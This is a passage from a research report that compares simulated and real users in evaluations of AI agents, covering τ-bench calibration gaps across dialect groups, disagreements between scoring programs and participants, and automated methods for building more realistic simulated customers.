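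| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 50% figure from simulated customers is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not have known that its agent served the second group much worse. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range. The differences between countries were not significant.

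The reason the agent did worse is less clear. The two American groups wrote messages of about the same length and were equally polite. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got details wrong, such as the item (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%), so it may have misunderstood them. But participants could also misread the task, and the program would count that as the agent's failure. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations with people, they held the participant responsible in 62.2% of them and the agent in 24.5%. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%.

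Some of the instructions on the task cards are hard to follow. One customer wants to split a payment between two cards. If that is impossible, they want to cancel the most expensive item. Failing that, they want to switch everything to the cheapest version if doing so brings the total down to $1,131, and otherwise to cancel the whole order. A real customer with this problem would know what they wanted without having to keep rereading a card. The study therefore can't separate how well the agent understood each group from how well the task cards suited that group.

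Telling the model whom to imitate did not reliably reduce the calibration error. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city lowered the error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that Chen (2026) found that simulated customers make real differences between groups look smaller.

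### When the program and the customer disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program had marked as successes. Participants were therefore about equally likely to report success whether the program had marked a conversation as a failure or a success.

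The program's check and the participants' survey partly measured different things. The survey had a separate answer for requests the agent refused because of company policy, and 81% of the conversations with that answer passed the program's check. In those cases the agent probably did the right thing, even though the customer didn't get the refund. Such refusals may account for much of the 33%.

The 70.6% is harder to explain. The program can be too strict, for example when an agent gives a saving as "about $54" instead of "54.04", and later audits found mistakes in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. But participants can also be too generous. If the agent sent the refund to the wrong card, a real customer would find out from their bank statement, while someone playing Mei Davis would never know. Neither verdict is reliable by itself, but someone with access to the database and the policy could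 read a sample of the disputed conversations and decide which verdict was right.

Simulated users are also poor substitutes for people when answering the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more human-like than participants did, by 55% of the scale's length, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It rated the agent slightly lower than people did on completing the task. Developers who relied on these ratings would think their agent was pleasant to deal with, even if customers found it robotic.

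### Participants who follow or inform

Other studies have found much closer agreement between people and models. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants for smart glasses, which see what the wearer sees and tell them what to do, for example by reminding someone about to leave home that the fridge is open. The wearer does all the physical work, so the person becomes the solver in this report's terms. In the benchmark, a language model plays the wearer in a simulated house, and a program checks where everything ends up.

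As a check, three people took over the wearer's part on 36 of the 120 tasks. The table shows how often each assistant got its wearer to complete the task.

| Assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as the wearer | Average with three people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 21.3% |

The two middle assistants swap places, but they are only about one task apart in both rankings. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the same tasks succeeded with the simulated user as with people when Claude Fable 5.1 was the assistant. On average, the simulated user's outcome matched a person's on 84.3% of tasks, and two people's outcomes matched on 85.2%. The agreement is substantial, since unrelated outcomes would match about 52% of the time at these success rates. But with 36 tasks and three people, the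 comparison can't rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers say it is not a test of equivalence.

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tested an agent that had to answer a question by messaging colleagues in an invented organisation, each of whom held different documents. Normally language models play all the colleagues. In 100 tasks, a person played one whom the agent needed to contact, and supplied that colleague's information. The agent's answers scored 50 out of 100 on average with the person and 44 without. People asked more clarifying questions than the models and wrote slightly more. The researchers call the results qualitatively similar, which is fair, but the sampling error is large enough that the true difference could be zero or more than 15 points. Language models also still played most of the colleagues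 in the human condition, which would make the two conditions more alike.

The participant's role may explain much of the contrast with τ-bench. A customer decides what to reveal, when to object and when to give up. The wearer was told to follow the assistant's guidance rather than their own intentions. The model playing the wearer completed every task with perfect guidance and none without guidance, so the result depended almost entirely on what the assistant said. A colleague with a document has a little more freedom, but if the agent asks for a department's budget, there is usually one right answer.

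Still, a model in a follower's role doesn't necessarily behave like a person. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users spoke far more often than real participants, who mostly worked in silence, and often announced their next action. The simulated users also exaggerated differences in skill. Simulated novices succeeded 25% of the time and simulated experts 100%, while real participants went from 50% in their first unassisted attempt to 79.3% in their last. Unrealistic behaviour may be just as common in a follower's role but matter less, since a wearer who walks to the right cupboard gets the same result whether or not they talk on the way.

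The τ-bench results also weaken the explanation based on the participant's role, since some simulated customers made requests and still matched people's success rates well. The studies also differ in their agents, tasks and measures. A fairer test would use the same household tasks twice, once with the participant asking an agent to do the work and once with the participant doing it under an assistant's guidance. If the same simulator matched people only in the second version, the role would be the likely reason.

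### Building less cooperative simulators

Telling the model to be more difficult can make it a worse simulated user. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. Across 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its score on the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

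*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes a more systematic attempt. Instead of writing one set of instructions by hand, the researchers had a program write up to ten personalities for each task and then improved the program automatically. One round works like this:

1. The program writes the personalities, such as a distracted commuter or a customer worried about privacy. The goal of the task stays the same.
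2. A model plays each personality in a conversation with an agent.
3. Software reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as the average length of the customer's messages and how often they push back.
4. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations estimates how likely it is that a person wrote the messages. A second score measures whether the personalities cover the range of real customers, so that the program can't succeed by making everyone angry.
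5. Another language model reads the scores and some of the best and worst conversations, and edits the program.

The real conversations for the customer-service tasks were the 495 from Zhou and colleagues' study. The program began with general traits such as "terse" and ended with precise instructions, for example to leave the order number out of the first message or answer only one question at a time. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, similarity to people on the four groups of habits rose from 57.1 to 74.5, compared with 93.4 for people. This score leaves out the agent's success rates, so it doesn't show whether the new simulated customers better predict how an agent will do.

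The researchers then ran two tests with people. In the first, 16 people read 87 conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They said yes for 80.4% of the new simulated customers, 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the ordinary simulated customers. The realism is impressive, but lower-case letters and missing punctuation can convince a reader without making the customer any harder to serve.

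The second test was live and compared two agents, not two simulators. The researchers trained both agents from the same model on the same amount of data, one only on conversations with ordinary simulated customers and the other on a mixture that included conversations with the new simulated customers. Thirty-six participants played the customer in 239 chats without knowing which agent they were talking to.

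| | Ordinary simulated customers only | Mixture with the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent did something unwanted | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The researchers report a 23% improvement in success relative to the lower figure, which is a difference of 6.9 percentage points. With about 120 chats per agent, the 95% interval would be roughly ±12 points if all the chats were independent. It is probably wider, because each participant contributed six or seven chats. A task-by-task comparison found a stronger effect, in which the agent trained on the mixture had about twice the odds of success. That result is encouraging, but it needs a larger test.

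The way the researchers ran the chats may also have favoured the second agent. To stop participants from typing out everything at once, the software showed them the facts of their case a few at a time. It also displayed cards, updated by a language model, with optional suggestions for what to say and how to behave. Participants therefore gave information gradually, which is what the agent had practised with. Real customers may well do the same, but in these chats the software was partly responsible.

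### Testing widely, then confirming with people

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing agents on all the tasks with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. Researchers would report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. Using several simulators in the first step would catch results that depend on one model's behaviour, but not errors that all the models share, such as being too helpful.

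The smaller set of conversations with people may still have to be fairly large. Suppose one agent succeeds in 70% of conversations with simulated users and another in 60%, and their true success rates with people match those figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 350 independent conversations with each agent, or fewer if people used both agents on the same tasks. That is practical for two or three finalists but not for 30 versions of an agent. It makes sense to reserve participants for close decisions and claims about real users, and to recruit them from the groups the agent will serve. In *Lost in Simulation*, testing only speakers of Standard American English would have seemed to confirm the simulated success rate of 50%.

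Even a perfect match in such a test would not show whether simulated users choose tasks as people do. In the τ-bench and τ²-bench studies, every participant and every simulator received an assigned goal, the design that gives task setters the least freedom. No participant could decide that returning a water bottle wasn't worth the trouble, ask for something the shop had no tool for, or switch to an easier request after the agent failed, as setters did in DeepMind's Playhouse. The studies therefore show only how well a model plays a user whose problem is already written, such as Mei Davis.

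To test whether simulated users can replace people, researchers would give people and language models the same environment without a goal and compare what they ask for. They would check whether the models' requests cover the same kinds of task in similar proportions, and whether the agent succeeds at them equally often. Researchers could compare opening requests before any agent acts, but they would need whole sessions to find out whether simulated setters also go easier on weak agents.
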